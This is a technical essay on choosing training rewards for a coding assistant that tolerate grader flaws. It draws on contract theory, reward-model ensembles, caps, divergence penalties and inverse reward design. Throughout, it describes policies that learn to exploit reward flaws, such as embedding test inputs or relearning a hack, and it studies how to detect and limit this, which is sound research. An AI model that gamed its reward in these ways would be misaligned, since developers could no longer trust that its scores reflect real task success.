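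For the final comparison, every policy should start from the original model. A policy that continues from an earlier version keeps some of what it learned, including how to exploit a flaw in the old reward, as Beigi and colleagues showed in an experiment. It has also had more training than the policy it replaces. Continuing from a checkpoint is useful for quick trials, and both ERA recipes do it. However, it was not among the four choices that clearly helped in *A Bird's-Eye View*. If the chosen scheme switches rewards partway through, the final run should include the whole schedule.

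The developer should stop revising the reward when the gains are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same version. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and each version gets three runs. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gain of 1 point could easily be chance. Confirming a gain of 2 points would take about 18 runs of each version. At this stage, repeating the best version is more useful than another revision. If reviewers still find faults in a policy whose score has stopped improving, the developer should improve the measure of success before revising the reward again.

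## Predicting the response to an untried reward

A developer has to run training again to see the effect of each change to a reward. Predicting the effect from earlier runs could make some of the new runs unnecessary. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employer has seen how a worker behaves under a few pay schemes and wants to choose a new one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask formula requires the worker's costs of effort, which employers rarely know, so it doesn't solve this problem.

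### Pay schemes for an uncertain employer

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model. A worker chooses one of several behaviours. Each has a cost to the worker and produces each possible result with some probability. The employer sees only the result, so pay can depend only on that. Pay can't be negative. The worker picks the behaviour with the highest average pay minus cost.

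In the main example, the results are worth 0, 1 or 7 to the employer. Doing nothing costs the worker nothing and always produces 0. Moderate effort costs the worker 1 and is equally likely to produce 1 or 7. High effort costs the worker 2 and produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best scheme pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing for the others. On average, high effort then produces 6 and the employer pays 2.5, which leaves a profit of 3.5.

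But under this scheme, the worker gains exactly 0.5 from either high or moderate effort, and in the model, the worker breaks the tie by choosing high effort, which the employer prefers. If high effort actually costs 2.01, the worker switches to moderate effort and the profit falls to 2.5. A cautious employer can instead judge each scheme by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest average profit in any situation consistent with what the employer knows. The next section compares this rule with others for choosing under uncertainty.

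In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) assumed that the employer knows some of the worker's possible behaviours and their costs, but that the worker may have others. He proved that a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output, gives the employer the best guarantee. Suppose the share is one third, and some known behaviour would give the worker an average of 400 after costs. The worker will choose another behaviour only if it gives at least as much, so average pay is at least 400. The employer keeps twice what the worker receives, so the employer gets at least 800 on average.

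Carroll uses a graph of pay against output to show why no other kind of scheme does better. The employer knows a minimum for the worker's payoff and looks for the worst point on the graph that meets it. Carroll draws a straight line through that point that never falls below the pay curve. Paying according to the line gives the worker at least as much for every result, so the worker's minimum doesn't fall. The line also ties the employer's profit exactly to the worker's pay, so the employer's guarantee doesn't fall either. The result covers only schemes fixed in advance. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that choosing at random between linear contracts gives a higher guarantee whenever the best linear contract pays a share above zero.

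But employers usually can't observe costs. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2025) and *Data-Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) assume that the employer knows only which results the worker produced under earlier schemes. Both papers infer limits on the costs from the worker's choices.

### What two schemes reveal about costs

Suppose a worker chose behaviour 1 under scheme 1 and behaviour 2 under scheme 2. The employer knows how often each behaviour produces each result, so they can calculate what either scheme would pay for either behaviour.

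| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | 10 | 14 |
| Average pay under scheme 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Average pay under scheme 2 | 8.4 | 9 |

Scheme 1 earns the employer 10 − 4 = 6, and scheme 2 earns 14 − 9 = 5.

Write v₁₂ for the pay under scheme 1 for behaviour 2, and likewise for the other three combinations. Let c₁ and c₂ be the unknown costs of the two behaviours. Under scheme 1, the worker could have earned 0.5 more with behaviour 2 but did not choose it, so behaviour 2 must cost at least 0.5 more than behaviour 1. Under scheme 2, the worker did choose behaviour 2 for an extra 0.6, so it costs at most 0.6 more. In symbols,

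v₁₂ − v₁₁ ≤ c₂ − c₁ ≤ v₂₂ − v₂₁

The width of this range is

φ = v₁₁ + v₂₂ − v₁₂ − v₂₁

which is 0.1 here. If φ were negative, the lower limit would exceed the upper one, and no costs could explain both choices. Either the worker did not choose the best behaviour each time, or the costs changed in between.

With three or more schemes, checking each pair isn't enough, because every pair can be consistent when the full set is not. Burkett and Rosenthal give an example with three behaviours. One pair of schemes shows that behaviour 1 costs at least 0.5 more than behaviour 2, and another shows that behaviour 2 costs at least 0.5 more than behaviour 3. Behaviour 1 must then cost at least 1 more than behaviour 3, but the remaining pair shows that it costs at least 0.5 less.

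The full test adds up what each behaviour earns under the scheme that produced it, then recalculates the total for every possible reassignment of the behaviours among the schemes. The behaviours pass if no reassignment gives a higher total. In the example, the original total is 4.5, but rotating the behaviours among the schemes gives 6, so they fail.

### One known scheme

If the employer has tried only scheme 1, no other scheme has a better guarantee. Antic and Georgiadis prove this by considering the average pay a new scheme would give for behaviour 1.

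If the new scheme pays less for behaviour 1 than scheme 1 did, the worker might prefer to do nothing, because behaviour 1 might have cost the worker exactly what scheme 1 paid for it. The employer's profit would then be zero. If the new scheme pays more, the worker may have no better alternative and carry on as before, so the employer would pay more for the same output.

The new scheme might also pay the same on average for behaviour 1 but reward individual results differently, in which case some result that behaviour 1 sometimes produces must earn more than before. The worker might know a free behaviour that rarely produces this result and otherwise produces nothing. If behaviour 1 costs the worker almost as much as it pays, the slightly higher reward for that result will make the worker switch, and the employer's profit will fall to almost nothing.

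The proof relies on the employer knowing little about costs. In the example, scheme 1 pays 4 for behaviour 1, so the employer knows only that the behaviour costs between 0 and 4. Suppose the employer learned from another source that it costs at most 0.4. A 20% share of output would then leave the worker at least 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 = 1.6 after costs. The employer keeps four times what the worker is paid, so this share guarantees the employer 6.4, compared with 6 from scheme 1. Outside information about costs can therefore be as useful as another trial.

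### Two known schemes

A second scheme can supply enough information to improve the guarantee. Label the schemes so that scheme 1 is the more profitable, and write y₁ and y₂ for the value of the output under each behaviour. By the theorem of Antic and Georgiadis, a new scheme built on scheme 1 has the best guarantee if

√(y₂ − v₁₂) − √φ > √(y₁ − v₁₁)

The mixture combines scheme 1 with one that gives the worker the full value of the output. The weight on full output is √[ φ / (y₂ − v₁₂) ], and the guarantee is the square of the left-hand side. A mixture built on scheme 2 is best when a similar condition holds, with y₁ − v₂₁ in place of y₂ − v₁₂. If neither condition holds, the employer should keep scheme 1.

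In the example, y₂ − v₁₂ is 9.5, the profit the employer would make if the worker chose behaviour 2 at scheme 1's rates. The left-hand side is 3.08 − 0.32 = 2.77 and the right-hand side is 2.45. The new scheme therefore puts a weight of about 0.90 on scheme 1 and 0.10 on full output, and the guarantee rises from 6 to about 7.65.

The reasoning behind the formula takes three steps:

1. Whatever the worker does under the mixture, call it X, must be at least as attractive as behaviour 2.
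2. Under scheme 1, the worker preferred behaviour 1 to X, or did not have X available.
3. Adding these two comparisons cancels the unknown cost of X and leaves only the cost difference between behaviours 1 and 2, which is at most 0.6.

If the weight on full output is α, then the value of X minus what scheme 1 would pay for it is at least 9.5 − φ/α. The employer keeps a share 1 − α of that difference, which is at least 0.9 × (9.5 − 1) = 7.65 when α = 0.1. A larger α would give away too much of the profit, and a smaller one would make φ/α too large.

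If the worker responded to the mixture with behaviour 2, the employer would make about 8.5. The worst case is a behaviour nobody has seen, which works like behaviour 2 about 90% of the time and otherwise produces nothing.

Suppose scheme 2 pays only 6 for behaviour 1 instead of 8.4. The worker then earned 3 more by choosing behaviour 2, so its extra cost could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, and φ is 2.5. The mixture's guarantee is about 2.3, so the employer should keep scheme 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the new scheme is better only if φ is below about 0.4. A second trial is therefore most useful if the worker changes behaviour for a small difference in pay.

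If both known schemes pay the worker a fixed share of output, no other fixed share gives the employer a better guarantee than the better of the two. A share between them might produce only the less productive behaviour, and a share above both might only raise the worker's pay for the more productive one.

Burkett and Rosenthal reach similar results by a different method, and in their two-scheme example the guarantee rises from 15 to 16. With more than two known schemes, the best new one may need to combine several of them. In their example with four known schemes, the best known scheme guarantees 2, the best mixture of one known scheme with full output guarantees 4, and a mixture that includes two known schemes guarantees at least 4.375.

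### What happened with real workers

Antic and Georgiadis applied their method to an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each person worked under one of seven pay schemes. One offered no performance pay, four paid a fixed rate per point, and two paid a bonus of 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points. Average scores ranged from 1,521 points with no performance pay to 2,188 with the larger bonus.

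The researchers treated each of the 127 non-empty subsets of the seven schemes as the employer's past experience and looked for a better scheme, for a range of values per point. In every case, the best scheme already tried had the highest guarantee. This was certain in advance for at least 17 subsets, namely the seven with one scheme and the ten pairs that contain only fixed rates or no performance pay. The other subsets are not independent tests, because they overlap heavily and all come from one task. For subsets of three or more, the researchers also used an approximate search that could have missed a better mixture. Still, the result suggests that the condition for a new scheme may be hard to meet in practice.

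*A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) draws much more from the same experiment by making more assumptions. An employer gives a random half of its workers a different pay scheme and compares the results. Suppose a firm earns $10 per knife set before pay, each seller sells 50 sets at $4 per set, and raising the rate to $4.40 increases sales to 53 per seller. The three extra sales bring in $18 after pay at the old rate, but the raise costs $20 on the other 50. The firm should therefore consider lowering the rate.

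Georgiadis and Powell predict the effect of other changes, including bonuses, by treating effort as a single quantity. They assume that workers increase it until the added burden equals the added reward, and that the employer knows how much workers value money. The comparison then shows which results become more likely with more effort and how strongly effort responds to incentives, which is enough to predict the effect of any small change in the scheme. Predicting the effect of a large change also requires assuming that the burden rises with effort according to a power law, and that extra effort shifts the results in the same way at every level of effort.

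With data from two fixed rates, the method predicted average performance under other fixed rates with a typical error of 0.66%. Predictions from fixed rates to bonuses, or the reverse, were off by 2.28%. Both errors were smaller than the average difference in performance between schemes, 6.40%, so the predictions were informative. In a second experiment, on data entry, the error was 5.14%, compared with a typical difference of 31.93%.

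The researchers also estimated that a scheme designed from one comparison would achieve 68% of the possible gain in profit, or 75% in the data-entry experiment. They calculated these gains with a model fitted to the experimental data. Nobody worked under the recommended schemes, so the evidence for these estimates is weaker than the evidence for the predictions of performance.

The two methods draw such different conclusions from the key-pressing data because Antic and Georgiadis allow for behaviours that nobody has observed, while Georgiadis and Powell assume that a new scheme changes only how hard people work. A policy that learns to exploit its tests is making a different kind of effort, so Georgiadis and Powell's more precise method is likely to fail when a developer most needs a warning. They discuss an extension to several kinds of effort, but an exploit that no policy has yet used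 would not appear in the data.

### Scoring every policy under every reward

These economists studied people, so applying their reasoning to training is an untested inference. The analogy treats the policy as the worker and the reward as pay. The "cost" of a behaviour is whatever keeps training from reaching it, such as the KL penalty and the difficulty of learning it from the starting model in the available steps. The main assumptions are that training finds the behaviour with the highest reward minus cost, and that this cost does not depend on the reward.

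Under this assumption, the developer of the coding assistant can calculate φ without another training run. Each trained policy writes programs for the same requests, and the developer scores all the programs under both rewards.

| | Policy trained on all-or-nothing scoring | Policy trained on partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average all-or-nothing reward | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Average partial-credit reward | 0.74 | 0.80 |

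Here φ is 0.62 + 0.80 − 0.58 − 0.74 = 0.10. The cost of the partial-credit policy's behaviour is between 0.04 lower and 0.06 higher than the cost of the all-or-nothing policy's behaviour.

The developer is considering a third reward, which gives partial credit but subtracts 1 from any program that contains the test inputs word for word. Suppose 2% of the all-or-nothing policy's programs do this, compared with 20% of the partial-credit policy's. Under the new reward, the two policies would average 0.72 and 0.60. Any advantage the partial-credit policy's behaviour has apart from reward can offset at most 0.04 of this 0.12 gap, so training on the new reward should not reproduce that behaviour. With a penalty of 0.5, the averages would be 0.73 and 0.70. That gap is only 0.03, which is less than 0.04, so neither behaviour can be ruled out.

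The same assumption lets a developer predict behaviour that neither policy has shown. If the developer changes the reward and retrains from the same starting model, the new policy must do at least as well as the old one on the difference between the two rewards. Here the difference is the penalty, so no more than 20% of the new policy's programs should contain the test inputs. The calculation does not limit how many programs store the inputs in another form.

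Cross-scoring can't show which policy's behaviour a blend of the two original rewards would favour. An equal blend gives the two policies average scores of 0.68 and 0.69, a difference well within the possible range of costs. Any other weighted average of the rewards also gives a difference within that range, so the developer has to train a policy on the blend to find out.

The scores should come from the requests and graders used in training, because those determined what the policy learned. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) studies a worker who has wrong beliefs about what each action leads to. In 20 small simulated problems, the employer promised such a worker more pay than one with correct beliefs, but ended up paying it less. The worker had made the best choice according to its own beliefs, but would look irrational to anyone who assumed those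 beliefs were correct. Similarly, a policy may be well adapted to its practice problems but do badly on new ones. Scoring policies on new requests could therefore produce a negative φ even if both runs optimised their rewards perfectly.

Yılmaz and colleagues also let the employer infer from the worker's choices which of several possible beliefs the worker holds. Their method requires knowing the costs of the worker's actions, so it can't replace the comparison of rewards described here.

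### Using the KL penalty as a measured cost

If training includes a KL penalty, the developer can measure part of what offsets the reward. The penalty is β times the policy's KL distance from the starting model, which the developer can estimate from the policy's own answers. For example, if β is 0.01 and the distances are 8 for the all-or-nothing policy and 5 for the partial-credit policy, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.05. The second minus the first is −0.03, which lies within the range from −0.04 to 0.06, so the penalty alone could explain both policies. If the difference were −0.07, other factors would have to account for at least 0.03.

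The penalty does not change φ, because each policy's penalty is added once and subtracted once in the formula. It only shows how much of the cost difference remains unexplained. If the penalty were the only cost and training were perfect, the developer wouldn't need these limits, because the exponential formula from the section on screening would give the response to any reward. Developers who train without a KL penalty have no such measurement.

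### Runs that stop short of the best behaviour

Training seldom finds the best possible behaviour. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by assuming that the worker may choose any behaviour whose payoff is less than δ below the best, including whichever of these is worst for the employer.

If each of two training runs can fall short by up to δ, the range of possible cost differences extends by δ at each end, so its width grows from φ to φ + 2δ. In the coding example, a shortfall of 0.02 would widen the range from 0.10 to 0.14. Its lower end would move from −0.04 to −0.06, still high enough to rule out the partial-credit policy's behaviour under the penalty of 1.

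A negative φ then measures how badly training did. Suppose the all-or-nothing policy averages 0.60 on the all-or-nothing reward and 0.80 on partial credit, while the partial-credit policy averages 0.63 and 0.81 on the same two rewards. The partial-credit policy is better by either measure, so its behaviour may cost more to learn. The all-or-nothing scores imply that the extra cost is at least 0.03, but the partial-credit scores imply that it is at most 0.01. φ is therefore −0.02, and if costs are fixed, at least one of the runs fell short by 0.01 or more.

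Before drawing that conclusion, the developer has to allow for chance. Only the difference between each program's two rewards matters. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 and each policy writes 2,000 programs, the standard error of φ is about 0.0095. A value of −0.02 is therefore about two standard errors below zero, not counting the variation between seeds. With several seeds per reward, the developer should calculate φ for each pairing of runs and check whether the sign is consistent.

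In the employment example, small shortfalls can remove the whole benefit of a new scheme. The worker may fall short under scheme 1, scheme 2 and the mixture, so φ becomes φ + 3δ in the three-step argument. At δ = 0.1, this term rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the guarantee drops from 7.65 to about 6, which is no better than the profit from scheme 1.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues show how sensitive the best scheme can be even if the employer knows all the costs. With all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let OPT be the employer's highest profit from a worker who always chooses perfectly. If the worker can fall short by δ, the employer can still guarantee at least

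OPT − 2√δ + δ

In some cases, the employer can do hardly any better than this, so for δ = 0.01 the loss can reach 0.19, nineteen times the worker's shortfall. To limit the loss, the employer moves each payment some way towards the value of the result, which is the same as adding a share of full output. A worker who settles for slightly lower pay then can't reduce the employer's profit by much. By analogy, imperfect training should do less harm when the reward resembles the intended outcome than when the two merely share the same best policy.

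### Where the comparison with employment fails

Unlike an employer, who keeps nothing after handing over the full value of the output, a developer gives up nothing by raising the reward. The trade-off that determined the weight of 0.10 therefore disappears. If the developer could score the intended outcome perfectly, the best reward under the employment model would be that score alone. The limits on costs and the cross-scoring test can still apply because they do not depend on who pays.

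Usually, though, the developer can't score the intended outcome for every program. At Khatri and colleagues' usual batch size, a 1,000-step run produces 768,000 answers. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 12,800 hours. The developer could instead send a random 10% of the answers to reviewers and use their scores in place of the ordinary reward for those answers. On average, this gives the same reward as a mixture with a weight of 0.10 on the reviewers' scores. It would take 1,280 hours of review, and a larger weight would take more. But the reviewers' scores only approximate the intended outcome, so the employer's guarantee would not apply.

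The most serious difference is that the reward can affect how hard a behaviour is to learn. A correct program may be too hard to learn under all-or-nothing scoring but easy with partial credit. The difficulty also depends on what the policy has learned before. Beigi and colleagues' policy returned to hacking much faster than it had first learned it. A negative φ could therefore result from a change in difficulty, and a positive φ doesn't prove that the difficulty stayed the same.

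Changing the starting model between runs also limits what earlier runs can rule out. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studied an employer who hires several workers in turn and learns from each. If all the workers have the same possible behaviours, the employer learns both from what a worker did and from what the worker could have done but didn't. The best scheme for the last worker is then a repeat of an earlier scheme, an earlier scheme with a share of the remaining output added, or a linear contract. If later workers may have new abilities, every behaviour seen so far is still possible, but earlier choices no longer rule anything out, because a later worker may be able to do something that earlier ones would have preferred. The last scheme should then be linear. Unlike the employers in the earlier models, Liu's employer also observes the cost of each chosen behaviour.

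Policies trained from the same starting model are like workers with the same abilities. A policy trained from a more capable model has new abilities, so the fact that an older policy never used an exploit is no evidence that the new one won't. The developer should calculate φ only for policies that started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps.

Even then, the assumption of fixed costs needs testing, and the next training run can test it without any extra training. Before the run, the developer records what the assumption predicts, such as that at most 20% of programs will contain the test inputs. If the trained policy exceeds that limit by more than chance variation, the developer should stop using cross-scoring to rule out behaviours in that project. A result below the limit is weaker evidence, because a penalty would probably reduce the behaviour it targets even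 if costs were not fixed.

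## Choosing a reward that tolerates error

Earlier runs can rule out some of the ways a policy might respond to a reward, but more than one usually remains possible. The developer therefore has to choose a scheme without knowing whether the final run will expose a flaw in the grader. The developer can use a decision rule to compare schemes under this uncertainty, and can also make the reward or the training procedure more cautious so that an undiscovered flaw does less harm.

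### Three decision rules

Suppose three schemes for the coding assistant combine tests with a learned reward model for code quality. Scheme A gives the reward model a large weight, B a moderate one and C almost none. The reward model is exploitable if the policy would learn to exploit a serious flaw in it during training, and sound otherwise. The table gives illustrative numbers for how often the policy trained under each scheme would achieve the intended outcome.

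| Scheme | Sound grader | Exploitable grader | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 38 points |
| B | 70% | 55% | 10 points |
| C | 60% | 58% | 20 points |

Maximin means choosing the scheme with the best worst case, which is C at 58%. This makes sense if a bad policy could do irreversible damage, but it leaves every other case out of the decision. C scores 10 points lower than B when the grader is sound and 3 points higher when it is exploitable, and a 3-point gap could easily be chance variation between runs.

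Minimax regret also counts missed gains. A scheme's regret is the gap between its result and the best result in the same situation. B falls 10 points short of A if the grader is sound and 3 points short of C if it is exploitable, so its largest regret is 10, the lowest of the three. The rule needs no probabilities, but its choice can depend on schemes that nobody would pick. Suppose B scored 45% with an exploitable grader. Its largest regret would be 13, still lower than C's. If the developer then dropped A from the list, C's largest regret would fall to 10 and the rule would choose C, even though the results for B and C had not changed.

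Expected value uses every number in the table, but it requires a probability p that the grader is exploitable. The averages are 80 − 60p for A, 70 − 15p for B and 60 − 2p for C. A is best if p is below 22%, B between 22% and 77%, and C above that. A rough estimate of p is therefore often enough to choose B, but choosing A takes much stronger evidence. By the earlier formula for clean runs, twelve runs of A without a failure would bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to about 22%. Averaging also weights every percentage point equally. If a policy that fails 80% of the time would be a disaster, the developer should replace the 20% with a lower value before averaging.

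At p = 30%, B averages 65.5%. A developer who knew beforehand whether the grader was exploitable would pick A or C accordingly and average 73.4%. A perfect check of the grader would therefore raise the average by about 8 points, more than B's lead over either other scheme.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to make a reward more cautious is to score each output with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k:

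- the mean, (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the charge for disagreement

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.5 and five reward models score an honest program 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. They score an exploit 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 3.8, because the fifth model badly overrates it.

| Combined score | Honest program | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 |
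| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus λ times variance | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the honest program, and the other two methods do the reverse. If all five models had given the exploit 1.4, all three methods would have ranked it higher.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaces human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different seeds, and in one condition flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final score given by the large model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance did not lead to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 samples per request, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

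Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, β had to be 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. The main comparison used three seeds, but most of the others used one. The large reward model also supplied the labels, so the experiment could not detect errors that the large and small models shared.

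Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared errors using human annotations. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including about answers that models with different pretraining rated much lower.

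Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. Even these did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. The members of each ensemble made the same mistakes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from one pretrained model, which is the weaker design in this comparison.

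Coste and colleagues found that the minimum worked well, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Part of the difficulty is that preferences determine only the differences between scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a request 5 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then depend on that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to reward-model training that keeps the scores centred near zero. A developer who uses the minimum needs a correction of this kind.

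Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of computing, so most later work looks for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, and takes the minimum of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even ensembles built from small add-ons to a shared model need extra memory and computing, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), one comparison found such add-ons more effective against reward hacking than separate final layers. Another approach averages the weights of several reward models into one. All these methods save computing by reusing the same pretraining, so their reward models probably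 have more errors in common than separately pretrained ones.

For the coding assistant, separately written test suites can serve as an ensemble that takes few resources. Requiring a program to pass three suites is the same as giving it the lowest of its three scores. If an exploit has a 10% chance of passing each suite, and the suites' errors are independent, it passes all three 0.1% of the time. If the suites all miss the same case, it may still pass all three 10% of the time.

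### Caps and constraints

A cap limits the reward any exploit can get and, with a KL penalty, how common any behaviour can become. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the exponential formula from the section on screening cannot raise an answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(B/β). For B = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so an exploit that starts at one in a billion can reach at most 0.002%, but one that starts at 0.1% could still come to dominate the policy's outputs. Lowering B/β to 3 would keep the second exploit below about 2%, but an honest solution that starts at 0.01% could then never exceed 0.2%.

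Wang and colleagues worked out which reward between 0 and B is best for the user if the developer's estimate of the user's preferences is correct. This reward is B for every answer valued above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. Each request has its own threshold, equal to the average value of the resulting policy's answers. In their earlier example, the slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral answer is worth 2. With B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, so the slanted answer earns 0 and the neutral one earns 3.

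Under this scheme, an answer whose estimated reward is far too high gets no more than one just above the threshold. But every exploit above the threshold still gets the full reward. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested an approximation of the scheme on language models, using guided decoding. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as each baseline's in more than 66% of comparisons on average. This figure counts ties as successes, so if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 60%.

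Constraints are useful when a reward has several parts and each helps only up to a point. Suppose reviewers find that a readability score above 0.7 usually means needless comments. The developer could stop rewarding readability above 0.7, or let the training procedure lower the weight on readability whenever the policy's average score exceeds that level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used such adjustable weights to train a language model on a reward with several parts. They found that the useful limit for one part depends on how it correlates with the others, so setting each limit separately can fail. Finding the limits requires measuring the intended outcome, though they also proposed a way to search for the limits within a single training run. A policy can still exploit one part of the reward while staying within that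 part's limit.

### Limits on distance from a trusted policy

A KL penalty is surprisingly small when training makes very rare behaviour common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence instead. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the trained policy's outputs, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The next table gives illustrative cases in which one behaviour becomes more common and everything else proportionally rarer.

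| Change in the behaviour's share | KL distance | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, 30% to 60% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Exploit, 0.1% to 13% | 0.51 | 17 |
| Exploit, one in a million to 13% | 1.41 | 16,900 |

When the exploit starts out a thousand times rarer, the KL distance not quite triples, while chi-squared grows about a thousandfold. The difference matters because rare outputs have little effect on any test of the reward that uses the starting model's answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward and the intended outcome over those answers, and measure gains in standard deviations over the same answers. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues then says that

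gain in intended outcome ≥ [ gain in reward − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ] / ρ

If ρ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for an honest solution and 0 otherwise, the first row of the table corresponds to a reward gain of 0.65. The square root is 0.29, so the intended outcome improves by at least 0.41 standard deviations. For the exploit that starts at 0.1%, the square root is 1.8, so the reward would have to rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement.

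For robots, the researchers compare how often the two policies reach each situation, because a small change in action probabilities can lead a robot into very different situations. When a language model only writes an answer, comparing the probabilities of whole answers is enough. They report that chi-squared penalties prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties in four settings, including a language model trained on human preferences.

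The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. Raising the probability of an honest solution to a hard request from 0.01% to 50% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500. The divergence is also hard to estimate, because a few very unlikely answers can dominate the average. The penalty offers little protection against flaws that training can exploit without moving far from the starting model, such as a reward for slightly longer answers when that model already writes many long ones.

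### Stopping before the outcome can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a rule for when to stop training if the developer knows how wrong the reward could be. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The reward and the intended outcome each correspond to a direction in which these frequencies could change. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the two directions.

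Suppose the next training step moves the policy at an angle α from the reward's direction, which is itself at an angle θ from the intended outcome's direction. The step is then at most α + θ from the intended outcome's direction. If that sum is no more than 90°, the step cannot make the intended outcome worse. Early steps can follow the reward's direction closely, but the limits of what any policy can do constrain later ones, so α grows. The rule is to stop before the first step where α exceeds 90° − θ.

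With θ at 30°, training continues while the steps stay within 60° of the reward's direction. With θ at 60°, it has to stop once the steps are 30° away from that direction, even if the reward could still rise a great deal. If the developer overestimates the error, training stops too early and misses real improvements. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates the error.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments where these angles can be calculated exactly. A language model has too many possible answers to list, and estimating θ would require knowing how far the reward can differ from the intended outcome, including on unseen behaviour. For the coding assistant, stopping when the held-out score falls is more practical, though it offers no such guarantee.

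### The written reward as evidence

The designer of a reward usually has particular situations in mind, and the reward may mean little elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Their model assumes that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp( b · V )

where V is the average intended reward that a policy following the written reward would earn in the designer's situations, and b is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in the designer's situations remain equally plausible if they were equally plausible at the start.

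Suppose a robot can reach its target in 4 steps across lava or in 8 steps around it, and each step costs 1 point. The designer never thought of lava, so −10, 0 and +10 are equally plausible rewards for crossing it. Crossing earns −4 on average and the detour earns −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. Crossing earns −14 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst-case rule because maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty.

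"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot on grid maps that had dirt and grass while the reward was being designed, with 5% lava added afterwards. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, including when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

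This method depends on where each reward's zero point is set, as does taking the minimum of an ensemble. Adding a constant to one possible reward leaves its best route unchanged but can make that reward look like the worst case. The researchers got the best results by measuring every reward relative to the average behaviour during design.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation of the intended one, and it has to solve a planning problem for many of them, so it is as impractical for language models as He and Dragan's method. The coding assistant's developer can still apply the idea by hand. If no practice problem involved deleting files, the written reward is not a reliable guide to deletion, so the assistant should ask before deleting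 anything.

### A recent gridworld result

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides the estimated value of each action by 1 + λU, where U combines the disagreement among several value estimates with the disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that offered a misleading reward, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274 over 100 episodes. Training took two to three times as much computation.

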